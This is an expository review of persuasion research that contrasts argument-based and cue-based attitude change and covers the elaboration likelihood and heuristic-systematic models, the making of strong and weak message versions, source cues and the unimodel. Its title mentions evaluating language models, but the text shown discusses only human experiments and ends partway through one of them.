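# Process measures that separate argument-based from cue-based persuasion, and their use in evaluating language models

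## Two ways a message can change an attitude

Social psychologists define persuasion as a change in someone's attitude caused by a message. An attitude is an overall evaluation of something, such as a policy, a product, or a group of people. It can change because the person weighed the reasons in the message, or because something other than those reasons, such as an expert's name, made the conclusion acceptable. Psychologists have spent about half a century developing experiments that distinguish these two causes, and researchers who study how language models (the systems behind chatbots) persuade people now need the same methods.

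Suppose Ruth and Karl read an article arguing that their city should charge drivers to enter the centre. Both rate the plan 40 out of 100 before reading and 50 afterwards. Ruth goes through the figures on bus delays, compares them with her own commute and finds the case fairly good. Karl skims the text, sees that a professor of transport signed it, and assumes the professor would know.

Ruth's and Karl's attitudes both changed by ten points, and a finer scale or a longer questionnaire would only measure that change more exactly. The two readers differ in how they would have responded to other versions of the article. Ruth would probably have kept her original view if the figures had been weak, but not if the article had merely been signed by a schoolboy. Karl would probably have changed his mind despite weak figures, but not if a schoolboy had signed the article. Nobody can read a second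 version as if they hadn't seen the first, so researchers randomly assign different versions to different groups and compare the averages. This tells them about groups of readers, and only indirectly about an individual like Karl.

### From learning a message to responding to it

In the 1940s and 1950s, Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale University worked from a model in which a message persuades at least partly to the extent that its audience learns and remembers its content. Greenwald (1968), in *Cognitive Learning, Cognitive Response to Persuasion, and Attitude Change*, called this view overpoweringly reasonable but showed that little evidence supported it. People who remembered more of a message were hardly more likely to agree with it, and credible sources changed opinions without changing what people remembered.

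One of his own experiments tested this directly. Students received twelve arguments about American foreign aid, six for and six against, and had to rehearse either one side or both. On an immediate test, students with a one-sided assignment recalled about 3.0 of their assigned arguments and 0.3 of the others. The assignment made no difference to their opinions, either then or a week later. Students who had seen only one side did end up with different opinions, so the arguments could persuade. Knowing that a credible other side existed was apparently enough to cancel the effect, even for students who could barely remember its arguments.

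Greenwald proposed that people are persuaded by their own responses to a message, including the agreements, objections and associations it prompts. A message persuades when it prompts supporting thoughts, and can push the reader the other way when it prompts objections. This became known as the cognitive response approach. In a study by Greenwald's student Robert Love, 68 people read a three-paragraph case for admitting Puerto Rico as a state or for electing the Secretary of State, and wrote a one-sentence reaction after each paragraph. With earlier opinion held constant, the favourability of those reactions correlated .52 on average with later opinion, while memory for the message's arguments correlated .03.

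The correlation of .52 does not prove that the reactions caused the opinions. Someone who has just decided in favour of Puerto Rican statehood will naturally write a favourable sentence about it. Greenwald even suggested that listed thoughts might serve as a measure of opinion, which would make it harder to treat them as its cause. Love's instructions also made people produce thoughts they might not otherwise have had.

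### The elaboration likelihood model

The cognitive response approach describes Ruth well but Karl less well, because he had hardly any thoughts about road pricing that could change his attitude. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) asked whether a message's effect depends on its substance or on the speaker's appearance and demeanour, and whether the resulting change lasts. In their model, the answers depend on how much the recipient thinks.

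Their word for this thinking is elaboration. *Elaboration and Validation Processes* (Briñol and Petty, 2015) defines it strictly as thinking in which a person adds something of their own to the information given, as Ruth did when she brought in her commute. Since nearly all thinking does some of this, Briñol and Petty use "elaboration" and "thinking" interchangeably. Elaboration runs along a continuum from almost none to a great deal, and how much a person does depends on two conditions.

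Motivation is the wish to think about the issue. Experimenters usually raise or lower it by changing involvement, which is how much the issue affects the recipient. People also differ in how much they enjoy thinking, a trait called need for cognition. The other condition is ability. A reader who knows nothing about the subject, or who has to watch flashing lights during the message, cannot examine the arguments even if she wants to.

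Elaboration can increase or reduce persuasion, depending on how strong the message's arguments are. Distraction makes a strong message less persuasive by interrupting favourable thoughts, and a weak message more persuasive by interrupting objections. Raising involvement has the opposite effect because people read more carefully and notice whether the arguments are strong or weak.

At the high end of the continuum, people change their attitudes by thinking about the reasons a message gives. The model's term for this is the central route, or argument-based persuasion. At the low end, a cue changes their attitudes with little thought about the reasons. This is the peripheral route, or cue-based persuasion. A cue is any feature of the message or its setting, such as the professor's signature in Karl's case, that can sway a person who has not weighed the arguments.

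*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) is the standard demonstration of the model. Students at the University of Missouri heard a proposal that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. When the exam was to start the following year, and so would affect the listeners, strong arguments persuaded more than weak ones and the source's expertise made no reliable difference. When the exam was ten years off, the source's expertise affected agreement but the quality of the arguments did not. Again, the number of arguments a student recalled was almost unrelated to how much the student agreed.

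### The heuristic-systematic model

Shelly Chaiken independently reached a similar division in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message* (1980). She separated systematic processing, in which people work through the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule such as "people generally agree with people they like". Such a rule saves effort but is less reliable, because it sometimes leads people to accept a conclusion they would have rejected on a closer look.

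The later version of the model describes when people examine a message's arguments. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) assumes that people prefer less effort to more, but also want to be confident enough in their judgments. On a given question, each person has an actual and a desired level of confidence, and thinks until the actual level reaches the desired one or capacity runs out. If a quick rule provides enough confidence, thinking stops there. Karl did not care much about road pricing, so the professor's name was enough. If he had driven into the centre every day, he would have wanted to be surer, and might have needed to read the article.

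For most purposes, systematic processing corresponds to the central route and heuristic processing to the peripheral one, though the second match is looser. A heuristic is a learned rule that has an effect only if it comes to mind and the person considers it a usable guide. The peripheral route also includes processes that involve no rule, such as classical conditioning, where an object becomes more attractive because it keeps appearing beside pleasant things.

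The models differ mainly on what happens when someone both notices a cue and thinks hard. Chaiken and Ledgerwood write that the elaboration likelihood model treats its two routes as mutually exclusive. O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, instead describes the routes as idealised ends of one continuum, with a mixture expected in the middle. O'Keefe's reading seems better, since Briñol and Petty also use the names of the routes as collective labels for whatever processes operate towards each end. In the elaboration likelihood model, cues do lose influence as elaboration rises. In the heuristic-systematic model, this trade-off is only one possibility. The two kinds of processing can also add to each other, or one can bias the other.

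Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran tested these possibilities in 1994 with an invented telephone answering machine, the XT-100. Participants read a favourable description that came either from *Consumer Reports*, a respected product-testing magazine, or from a Kmart sales pamphlet. The arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. Participants who thought their opinion hardly counted went by the source whatever the arguments were. The results for those who thought it counted, as Chaiken and Ledgerwood summarise them, depended on how source and arguments fitted together:

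- When the source and the arguments pointed in opposite directions, only the arguments mattered.
- When they pointed the same way, the arguments worked through people's thoughts and the source had a separate effect of its own.
- When the arguments were ambiguous, the source coloured the thoughts. Readers of the *Consumer Reports* version had more favourable thoughts about the same mixed description, and their attitudes followed.

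The ambiguous condition is the hardest to classify as one of two kinds of persuasion. These readers were thinking, and the effect came through their thoughts, but a name biased those thoughts. The elaboration likelihood tradition accepts this possibility. *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* (Petty and Briñol, 2008) lists five things that a single variable can do: act as a simple cue, serve as an argument, change how much people think, bias what they think, or alter their confidence in their thoughts. So the effect of an expert's name does not by itself show that nobody read the article. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) went further and argued for a single route to persuasion, which they called the unimodel. The rest of the method relies on a modest form of the distinction, as a difference in how much people think about the reasons.

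### What each route predicts

Ruth and Karl have both moved ten points, but according to both models, their new attitudes will behave differently. An attitude that comes from a good deal of thinking should last longer, hold up better against an opposing message, and do more to guide behaviour. Chaiken's explanation for why it lasts is that people who adopt a view because of what the message contained have more thoughts supporting it than people who adopt it because of who was speaking. If Karl learns next month that the professor has changed her mind, he will have little else to support his new attitude.

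Chaiken telephoned her participants about ten days after the laboratory session, on the pretext of a campus opinion survey, and reported support for the prediction. However, her high-involvement participants had responded more to six arguments than to two, and Petty and colleagues object that a large number of arguments can itself work as a cue. A later set of studies, described by Briñol and Petty, is closer to the case of Ruth and Karl. Cárdaba, Briñol, Horcajo and Petty gave people a message with compelling arguments in favour of a minority group, and varied how able and motivated they were to think about it. Prejudice fell equally under high and low thinking, but the reductions from high thinking lasted longer and stood up better to a later attack.

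The prediction is that argument-based change will persist, but persistence alone doesn't establish that arguments changed an attitude. An attitude can also last because the person sees the same endorsement every week. A researcher who finds persistence still has to show that people thought about the reasons.

### Thoughtful does not mean rational

In this literature, persuasion is "argument-based" when people think about the reasons and that thinking changes their attitude. Persuasion can be argument-based even if the reasons are unsound, the thinking is biased, or the conclusion is false.

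Careful thinking can be one-sided. Chaiken and Ledgerwood distinguish people who want an accurate view, people who want to defend a view they already hold, and people who want to make a good impression. All three groups may think hard, but the last two think selectively, usually while believing they are open-minded. In one experiment that Chaiken and Ledgerwood report, participants first read stories that primed them to think about either getting along with others or finding the right answer. They then read a balanced essay on whether broadcasters should announce election returns while polls are still open, expecting to discuss it with a partner whose opinion they knew. Both groups listed the same number of thoughts about the issue, but the group primed to get along moved much closer to their partner's opinion.

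Relying on a cue can also be sensible. Experts usually know more than the rest of us, and O'Keefe argues that when knowledge is specialised, it can be quite rational to take their word. Petty and colleagues quote an earlier paper's claim that "it may be irrational to scrutinize the plethora of counterattitudinal messages received daily". If the professor is good and Ruth's commute is unusual, Karl's opinion may be better founded than Ruth's.

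The central-route experiments give only limited reassurance that good arguments win when people pay attention, although O'Keefe takes some comfort in them. The "strong" arguments in the exam study were ones that had evoked mostly favourable thoughts in a pretest, and an unsound argument can do that too. A fluent argument built on a false statistic could therefore produce fully argument-based persuasion.

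### Three observations

An experimenter cannot tell from the score alone which kind of change a message produced, so the method relies on three further observations.

To test whether attitude change depends on argument quality, researchers can give some readers strong reasons for a road charge and others weak reasons for the same charge. If the strong version changes attitudes much more, readers must have been taking in the reasons. If both versions change attitudes equally, and they do differ in strength, something other than argument quality probably caused the change.

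Readers write down the thoughts they had, and the researcher can see whether these are about bus delays or the professor, and whether they favour the plan.

According to Briñol and Petty, people rely on a thought when they believe it is right or feel good about it, and otherwise set it aside. Two readers might write down the same objection, that the charge will hurt people who work nights, and still form very different attitudes because one is sure of it and the other suspects that the article dealt with it on a page he skipped.

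## Making strong and weak versions of a message

To test whether readers respond to argument quality, researchers need two messages that defend the same conclusion, one with strong reasons and one with weak ones. Persuasion researchers usually determine which reasons are strong by testing the arguments beforehand on a separate group of people and seeing what thoughts the arguments evoke.

Petty and Cacioppo define a message as strong if it evokes mostly favourable thoughts in people who are trying to think about it, and weak if it evokes mostly unfavourable ones. The definition does not depend on whether the arguments are true or valid.

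### The pretest procedure

The first three steps below follow Šorm (2010), *The good, the bad and the persuasive*, a dissertation on whether better arguments persuade more. The last two are needed for a fair comparison.

1. Collect arguments for one position, including some that seem strong to the researchers and some that seem weak.
2. Ask a group of readers how persuasive each argument is, and drop those on which readers and researchers disagree.
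3. Combine the remaining arguments into messages. Ask new readers to think carefully about one of them and list their thoughts, then classify each message by whether the thoughts mostly favour or mostly oppose the proposal.
4. Match the two messages on length, number of arguments, difficulty and the position they advocate. If this takes much rewriting, repeat the third step.
5. Check in the main study that the two versions still differ.

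The third step requires a weak message to provoke objections, not just leave people lukewarm. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that more thinking makes a weak message less persuasive, and this prediction depends on the message provoking objections.

Matching the strong and weak versions on features other than argument strength rules out other explanations for a difference in how well they persuade. If the strong version has nine arguments and the weak one six, readers who notice only the number of arguments will prefer the strong version. If the weak version is harder to read, readers may not understand it well enough to notice that its arguments are weak. If it asks for a more drastic policy, readers may reject it because of the policy rather than the arguments.

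The pretest readers should resemble the readers in the main study, since the same argument can be strong for one audience and weak for another. O'Keefe points out that people who already favour a proposal tend to have favourable thoughts about a message that supports it, so even poor arguments may provoke few objections. It is easier to produce both versions on a topic about which few people have firm views.

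The check in the main study should come after the attitude questions, because asking people to judge the arguments encourages them to examine arguments they might otherwise have skimmed. It should also focus on readers who had a reason to think about the message. Uninvolved readers may see no difference between the versions even if the materials are good, as the model predicts.

### The senior exam arguments

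The best-known materials are eighteen short arguments for the senior comprehensive exam. Based on a pretest, nine were classified as strong and nine as weak or very weak. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (Van Enschot-Van Dijk, Hustinx and Hoeken, 2002) examines all eighteen.

The first strong argument is based on a five-year study of such exams at Duke University, in which undergraduates' average grades rose by 31% after Duke introduced its exam, compared with 8% at similar schools without one. It also includes the claim that the exam seems to make students work harder and faculty teach better, and that other universities could probably expect the same. Another strong argument is that graduates would get higher starting salaries. One weak argument is that the exam would increase students' anxiety, and another is that it would bring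 more support from parents.

A student can prefer a higher salary to more anxiety without studying the evidence closely. But the two sets of arguments also differ in other ways. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman described the strong arguments as containing statistics and data, and the weak ones as containing quotations, personal opinions and examples. O'Keefe noticed that they also differed in how relevant the evidence was and whether the people cited had something to gain. Since all these features vary together, an experiment with these messages cannot show which of them readers responded to. Some are also uncomfortably close to cues, since whether a cited person has something to gain is a fact about the source.

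Other researchers' materials have similar problems. In *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders (2020) examined weak arguments from published studies. The consequences cited in these arguments were sometimes less favourable than those in the strong versions, sometimes irrelevant to the participants, and sometimes plainly undesirable. An argument that cites an undesirable consequence is an argument against the proposal, so readers who then turn against the proposal may have understood the message without evaluating any reasoning.

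### The circularity objection

O'Keefe's main objection is to the definition of argument strength. An argument counts as strong if people who think about it respond favourably, and the model then predicts that strong arguments will persuade people who think about them. In a passage from 1990 that Van Enschot-Van Dijk and colleagues quote, O'Keefe compares the usual result to the news that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried". If both versions persuaded highly involved readers equally, researchers would conclude that the arguments didn't really differ in strength, or that the readers weren't really thinking, rather than that the model was wrong.

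This seems right about how researchers would treat a failure, though the prediction is not quite as empty as the one about bachelors. The pretest measures thoughts in one group and the main study measures attitudes in another, and favourable thoughts could have been only weakly related to attitudes. The definition also doesn't specify how uninvolved readers will respond. Researchers could make the prediction riskier by agreeing in advance on separate checks of the arguments and of the readers' involvement. If both checks succeeded and the two versions still persuaded equally well, the result would count against the model.

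The usual reply, which Šorm describes, is that the strong and weak versions are a tool for detecting scrutiny, since only attentive readers should respond to the difference. For this purpose, it doesn't matter why one version is stronger. Areni (2003) objects in *The effects of structural and grammatical variables on persuasion* that researchers have generally treated argument quality as "an expedient methodological tool" and neglected it as a concept.

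The reply doesn't fully answer O'Keefe. Petty and Cacioppo acknowledged that they had ignored what makes some arguments cogent and others specious, so studies that use their definition can't establish that sound arguments persuade better than unsound ones. They also give no guidance on writing another strong argument, other than to test it on readers.

The difference between the strong and weak versions must also be noticeable to careful readers but not to people who are skimming. If skimmers notice it, different attitudes toward the two versions are poor evidence of careful thought, and if careful readers miss it, similar attitudes are poor evidence that nobody was thinking.

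### Likelihood and desirability

Most of the exam arguments have the same form: the exam will have a certain consequence, and that consequence is good. Such an argument can be weak because the consequence is unlikely or because nobody wants it. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, concluded from an experiment that the usual manipulation confounds likelihood with desirability. They called the likelihood component "argument strength" and the desirability component "argument valence". "Likelihood" and "desirability" are less confusing names, since a "strong" argument in the pretest sense may be strong in either respect.

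Areni and Lutz asked people to judge how desirable and how likely the consequences in the exam arguments were. According to Van Enschot-Van Dijk and colleagues, participants found the strong arguments' consequences more desirable than the weak arguments', but no more likely. Areni and Lutz suspected that likelihood takes more effort to judge. A reader has to examine the evidence and logic to decide whether an exam would raise salaries, but can tell at once that higher salaries would be welcome.

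To check whether the arguments were equal in likelihood, Van Enschot-Van Dijk and colleagues used a normative method, meaning one whose standards don't depend on readers' reactions. Two judges identified the type of each argument and answered a set of critical questions for that type. The Duke argument, for example, relies partly on explaining the better grades as the result of harder work and better teaching. The judges saw no reason to doubt that grades had risen, but they thought there could be other explanations, such as students no longer wasting time on irrelevant subjects, so even this strong argument was open to criticism.

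The table gives the answers as percentages of all answers for each set of arguments. Neutral answers make up the remainder.

| Judges' answers | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positive, overall | 89.7% | 71.4% |
| Negative, overall | 3.1% | 25.3% |
| Negative, about likelihood | 3.0% | 14.6% |
| Negative, about desirability | 0.0% | 10.7% |

The strong arguments were normatively better, as O'Keefe had supposed, and they were better on both components. Areni and Lutz's participants had apparently overlooked the flaws in likelihood. The weak arguments still received mostly positive answers, so an argument rated weak in a pretest is not necessarily fallacious.

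### When readers miss the flaws

Van Enschot-Van Dijk and colleagues then tested whether likelihood matters when desirability stays the same. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read about a new oral exam for graduating students, either at their own university the next year or at Leiden in about ten years. Every version promised better grades, better teaching and higher starting salaries, but the weak version gave poorer support for each promise:

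- It mentioned that the university whose grades had improved had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period.
- Its evidence for better teaching came from a teacher, where the strong version cited the Ministry of Education.
- Its evidence on salaries came from one hotel and catering school, where the strong version cited two universities.

The weak version persuaded students just as well as the strong one, even when the exam would affect them. But with only fifteen students in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the two involvement groups differed only modestly in how involved they felt. The null result on attitudes is therefore weak evidence by itself. Van Enschot-Van Dijk and colleagues acknowledge that the students may not have been motivated or able enough to notice the flaws, which is the kind of excuse O'Keefe had described.

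The listed thoughts are more informative. Students listed 302 thoughts, about five each, and only two mentioned the flaws. Half the students had read a version without the planted flaws, so the fairer figure is two out of perhaps 150, still almost none. The students were thinking about the exam, and those with more favourable thoughts had more favourable attitudes (r = .59), but they weren't thinking about whether tutorials could explain the grades. Anyone who looked only at the attitudes might have concluded that the students had ignored the arguments.

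Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken found a similar pattern with a larger design in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, varying involvement, desirability and likelihood separately. Texts with more desirable consequences persuaded more, while better support for the likelihood of those consequences made no difference. Involvement did not change either result. If this result holds up, it is a problem for using argument quality to detect elaboration, because uninvolved readers also responded to desirability. Readers may need very little elaboration to notice the difference between "higher salaries" and "more anxiety".

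Readers can judge likelihood to some extent. Several later experiments found that people accept claims more readily when the evidence for them is better, although the differences were smaller than those for desirability (Hornikx, Weerman and Hoeken, 2022, *An exploratory test of an intuitive evaluation method of perceived argument strength*). Schellens, Šorm and colleagues asked lay people to rank arguments and explain their choices, and found that they drew partly on general criteria from informal logic. People evidently have some standards for evidence, but it is unclear whether they apply them while reading about an exam.

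### Varying the two components separately

Hornikx and colleagues wrote four versions of an argument for each of 24 proposals, such as subsidies for eco-friendly washing machines. To vary desirability, they promised either a significant or a slight fall in water bills. To vary likelihood, they attributed the prediction either to a committee of the European Parliament or to Miele, which makes washing machines. A source's bias is a normatively good reason to doubt its prediction. But this method doesn't work in a study that also varies the source as a cue, because researchers couldn't tell whether an effect of the source came from the cue or the argument.

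The road charge from the earlier example allows a cleaner version. The argument is that the charge would make buses faster, and the evidence comes from another city of similar size.

| | Better evidence | Poorer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Large benefit** | Buses will be ten minutes faster. They were in the other city after it introduced a charge, and nothing else about its buses had changed. | Buses will be ten minutes faster. They were in the other city after it introduced a charge, and it had just opened new bus lanes. |
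| **Small benefit** | Buses will be one minute faster. They were in the other city after it introduced a charge, and nothing else about its buses had changed. | Buses will be one minute faster. They were in the other city after it introduced a charge, and it had just opened new bus lanes. |

All four versions support the same charge, and even the weakest describes a benefit. If readers prefer the top row to the bottom row, they have understood what the charge is supposed to achieve. A preference for the left column over the right is much better evidence that they weighed the reasoning, because it means they noticed that the bus lanes could explain the faster buses.

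A pretest is still necessary. Readers should say separately how likely they think the faster buses are and how much they would welcome them, because they may find ten minutes less believable than one. If nobody in the pretest notices the bus lanes, readers are not seeing the weakness in the right-hand column. The researcher then needs a more obvious flaw, or has to accept that the experiment can detect only unusually careful readers.

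### Asking readers to rate the arguments

Researchers can also ask people how strong an argument is. Xiaoquan Zhao and colleagues published a perceived argument strength scale in 2011. As Hornikx and colleagues describe it, the scale has nine items on topics such as whether the argument is plausible and important, how good it is overall, and whether it prompted favourable or unfavourable thoughts. For one item, people judge whether the statement would help their friends, for instance to quit smoking. Zhao's team tested the scale on anti-smoking and anti-drug advertisements, and its scores correlated highly with the results of thought listing. The scale is also much quicker to use than thought listing, because nobody has to code the thoughts.

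Hornikx and colleagues used eight of the nine items with 121 people in the Netherlands. On a seven-point scale, arguments with both a desirable consequence and good evidence averaged 4.47, while the other three versions averaged between 3.93 and 4.06. The scale could therefore detect differences that the researchers had created using normative criteria. Those differences had no reliable effect, however, on agreement with the proposals, which averaged between 4.80 and 4.92 for all four versions.

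Rated strength nevertheless predicted agreement across the whole set of arguments. This may be because the arguments supported 24 different proposals, some more appealing than others. People may have rated arguments for appealing proposals more highly, whatever the evidence, and would also have agreed with those proposals more. A wish to give consistent answers can't explain the pattern, because each person rated agreement with some proposals and argument strength for others.

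Ratings also reflect what people notice when asked to look. In another task, participants had 100 seconds to sort eight arguments into strong and weak. They classified 61% of the arguments with better evidence as strong, compared with 54% of those with poorer evidence. The Nijmegen students, who were freer to read as they liked, almost never mentioned the poor evidence.

Raters' prior opinions are another problem. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 840 British adults rated the same arguments about immigrants. People with favourable attitudes towards immigrants rated pro-immigrant arguments as stronger, and people with unfavourable attitudes did the same for anti-immigrant arguments.

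Other recent studies vary the logical quality of arguments and test whether people's ratings follow it. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann measured people's beliefs about political claims before asking them to judge arguments about those claims. In this line of work, good arguments explain why the claim is true, while bad ones offer no explanation and contain a fallacy. People's beliefs affected their ratings more than the quality of the arguments did. In *Facilitating and Hindering Accurate Perceptions of Argument Strength*, an experiment with 308 people, Montez and Harwood (2025) found that those who were more aware that they might be wrong were better at telling strong political arguments from weak ones.

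Ratings are still useful as a check despite these results. If researchers assign the versions at random, each version's readers should include similar shares of supporters and opponents, so a difference in average ratings still comes from the messages. A correlation between people's ratings and their attitudes is much harder to interpret, because someone who already liked the road charge will probably rate the arguments for it highly.

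### Which definition to use

O'Keefe separates two easily confused questions. The first is what makes the existing "strong" messages persuasive to people who think about them. The second is what makes an argument good, and whether good arguments persuade. Answering the second question requires a normative standard but not a complete theory of argument, because people can often agree that one argument is better than another while disagreeing about why. Hoffmann and Catrambone (2023) take a similarly modest approach and offer eight criteria for recognising objectively bad arguments.

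A pretest is enough for a study that only needs to separate argument-based from cue-based persuasion, provided readers can't identify the weak version just because it promises something unpleasant. The safest approach is to use a normative standard to decide which flaws to write into the weak version, pretest the messages to make sure attentive readers respond to those flaws, and use ratings only for the final check.

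| How researchers set or measure strength | Question it can answer | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretest: the thoughts the arguments evoke in attentive readers | Did readers in the main study take in the reasons? | It cannot show that sound reasons persuade better, and an obvious difference may need little thought to notice. |
| Normative standard: whether the arguments meet independent criteria | Do better arguments persuade more, and which flaws do readers notice? | Readers may miss the flaws, so equal persuasion does not show that they ignored the arguments. |
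| Ratings: how strong readers say the arguments are | Do readers see a difference between the versions when asked? | Ratings also reflect prior opinion, and a difference in ratings need not come with a difference in attitude. |

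## Choosing a cue that does not work as an argument

An experimenter who has strong and weak versions of a message also needs a cue. The source's expertise, fame and good looks are common choices. None of these is inherently a cue, because its effect depends on the topic and on how readers use it. One reader may see a professor's name and feel no need to read further, another may take it as evidence that the figures are right, and a third may take it as a sign that the article deserves attention.

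### The shampoo advertisement

Petty and Cacioppo ran into this problem in a 1980 study of a shampoo advertisement, which Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983) recount in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*. The study varied whether people expected the shampoo to go on sale locally, whether the arguments for it were strong or weak, and how attractive its endorsers were. As the elaboration likelihood model predicts, argument quality made more difference to people who expected to be able to buy the shampoo. But the endorsers' looks mattered equally to both groups, although the model predicts that they should matter less to people who expected to be able to buy it.

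The researchers suspected that an attractive endorser may have served as evidence that the shampoo worked, because anyone thinking carefully about a shampoo has good reason to look at the hair of the people recommending it. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers came up with it after seeing the results.

Petty and colleagues therefore repeated the study with a product and a cue that were less related. They showed 160 students a booklet of twelve advertisements, including one for an invented disposable razor called Edge. Its endorsers were either two sports celebrities or two ordinary-looking citizens of Bakersfield, California. A pretest had shown that most people considered celebrity irrelevant to the merits of a razor, although they liked the celebrities more.

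Half the students expected to choose a razor as a gift and to see Edge on sale in their city. The others, who were therefore less involved, expected to choose a toothpaste. On a scale from −4 to +4, the less involved students rated the razor 0.42 on average when citizens endorsed it and 1.53 when celebrity athletes did. Among the more involved students, the averages were 0.44 and 0.22, which did not differ reliably. This time the endorsers had the effect that the model predicts for a cue. But the students listed only about one thought each about the razor, which is too little to tell how they had interpreted the athletes.

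### Five roles for one feature

The table applies Petty and Briñol's list of five roles to the professor who signs the article on road charges. Petty and Cacioppo had already proposed the first four in 1986.

| What the professor's name does | When to expect it | Results that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as a simple cue | Readers think little. | The name raises agreement about equally with strong and weak arguments. The effect shrinks as readers think more, and their thoughts about the plan hardly change. |
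| Serves as an argument | Readers think a lot, and the name bears on the question. | The effect remains or grows as readers think more, and they list the name as a reason. It disappears on a topic where the name is irrelevant. |
| Changes the amount of thinking | Readers are unsure whether the message is worth the effort. | The name widens or narrows the gap between strong and weak arguments. |
| Biases the thinking | Readers think a lot, and the arguments are ambiguous. | Readers have more favourable thoughts about the same arguments, and their attitudes follow. |
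| Changes confidence in thoughts | Readers have thoughts to be confident about. | The thoughts stay the same, but attitudes follow them more or less closely. |

A study by Puckett, Petty, Cacioppo and Fisher illustrates how a source can affect how much people think about the arguments. A socially attractive source increased agreement when the arguments were strong and reduced it when they were weak, according to *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999). A simple cue would have increased agreement in both cases. If the researchers had used only strong arguments, they could easily have concluded that people just agree with attractive sources.

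Other roles are harder to separate. If careful readers agree more when a professor signs the article, they may have counted her knowledge as a reason, or they may have read the bus figures more charitably because of her name. Both could produce the same attitude scores. The thoughts readers list might help, because a reader who writes "she has studied this for years" is using the name as evidence, while "the delay figures look solid" could come from a biased reading. To detect the bias, a researcher has to compare readers who saw the same figures under different names.

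Chaiken and Maheswaran made this comparison in the answering machine experiment (*Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, 1994). Their index of thoughts included only favourable and unfavourable responses to product features mentioned in the message, so the higher scores for the ambiguous message in the *Consumer Reports* condition couldn't come from people simply writing that they respected the magazine. This bias in people's thoughts explained only part of the magazine's influence, because its name also affected attitudes independently of the measured thoughts.

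*The role of mood and message ambiguity in the interplay of heuristic and systematic processing* (1994) reports that when the arguments were ambiguous, a credible source influenced the attitudes of sad students more than those of happy ones, and biased the sad students' thoughts about the message. A researcher who wants a simple cue should therefore avoid messages of middling or mixed quality, because a source's name is less likely to change how people interpret arguments that are clearly strong or clearly weak.

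### When the number of arguments is the cue

The number of arguments is a particularly difficult case because researchers have used it both to detect careful reading and to show that people can be persuaded without reading carefully.

In her first experiment, Chaiken tried to detect careful reading. The analysis covered 183 students who read an interview with a university administrator. He argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should adopt a trimester system. He gave either two or six arguments, and either praised undergraduates or insulted them. Students in the high-involvement group expected to discuss his topic at a later session, while the others expected to discuss a different topic.

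On a 15-point scale, involved students moved about 3.0 points towards the administrator's position after six arguments and 1.3 after two. His likability made no reliable difference to them. Uninvolved students moved 2.6 points when the administrator was likable and 1.2 when he was unlikable. The number of arguments made no reliable difference to this group (about 2.3 points against 1.5).

The pattern is less secure than it looks, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the two effects differing significantly. Chaiken tested whether involvement changed the effects of the number of arguments and of likability, and neither result was significant (p = .24 and p = .25). Most of the effect of the number of arguments among involved students also came from the unlikable administrator. With him, they moved 0.5 points after two arguments and 3.3 after six, compared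 with 2.2 and 2.8 with the likable administrator.

Other measures support her interpretation better. Involved students spent longer reading and remembered more arguments. The number of favourable thoughts they had about the message correlated .41 with their opinion change, compared with .20 among uninvolved students. Even if every message had contained the same number of arguments, these results would suggest that involved students were attending to the content.

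Petty and Cacioppo showed in 1984 that the number of arguments alone can persuade. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) summarizes their finding that people who were apparently relying on simple rules agreed more with a message of nine arguments than with a message of three. People may learn from experience that strong cases tend to be long, and then assume that a long case is strong. They could apply this rule by glancing at the length of the page.

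Six arguments also give a careful reader more to think about than two, so either kind of persuasion could produce an effect of number. Also varying argument quality can help separate them. If nine weak arguments persuade better than three weak ones, readers are probably responding to the number. If extra strong arguments increase agreement while extra weak ones reduce it, readers are probably examining the arguments.

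The number of arguments doesn't always override other cues. In Chaiken's second experiment, 80 Toronto students read either one argument from a likable speaker or five from an unlikable one. Uninvolved students changed their opinions by 4.7 points after the single argument and 2.2 after the five. Involved students changed theirs slightly more after the five (3.7 points against 2.8), but that difference was not reliable. Since Chaiken varied the speaker and the number of arguments together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

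### The unimodel

Kruglanski and Thompson argue that cues and arguments persuade in the same way. In their unimodel, both are evidence, and people draw conclusions by combining that evidence with general beliefs they already hold. Suppose an environmental specialist says that freon destroys the ozone layer and should be banned. One listener believes that anything that damages the ozone layer should be banned, and accepts the conclusion because freon damages it. Another believes that experts' opinions are valid, and accepts the conclusion because the speaker is an expert.

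If the unimodel is correct, the classic experiments need another explanation. Kruglanski and Thompson reviewed thirteen prominent studies and judged that the cue was easier to process than the arguments in all of them, and usually much shorter. The 1981 exam study, for example, paired eight elaborated arguments with a short statement about the source. In two of the thirteen, including Chaiken's, the cue and arguments were about the same length. The cue came first in most of the studies and never came after the message. Uninvolved people may therefore have relied on source information simply because it was brief and came early, and involved people may have responded to arguments because they were willing to read something longer.

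To test this, Kruglanski and Thompson gave University of Maryland students a one-page résumé of a Mr David Whittaker, followed by his letter supporting the senior exam. The résumé described his work on either university curricula or physical education for primary school children. All the students read the same letter, which contained four moderately weak arguments and two strong ones.

In the first study, the exam would affect either the students' own university or universities elsewhere. In the second, the exam would affect all the students, but half had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while they read. The third study repeated this design and added a two-sentence summary of about 50 words as an alternative to the résumé.

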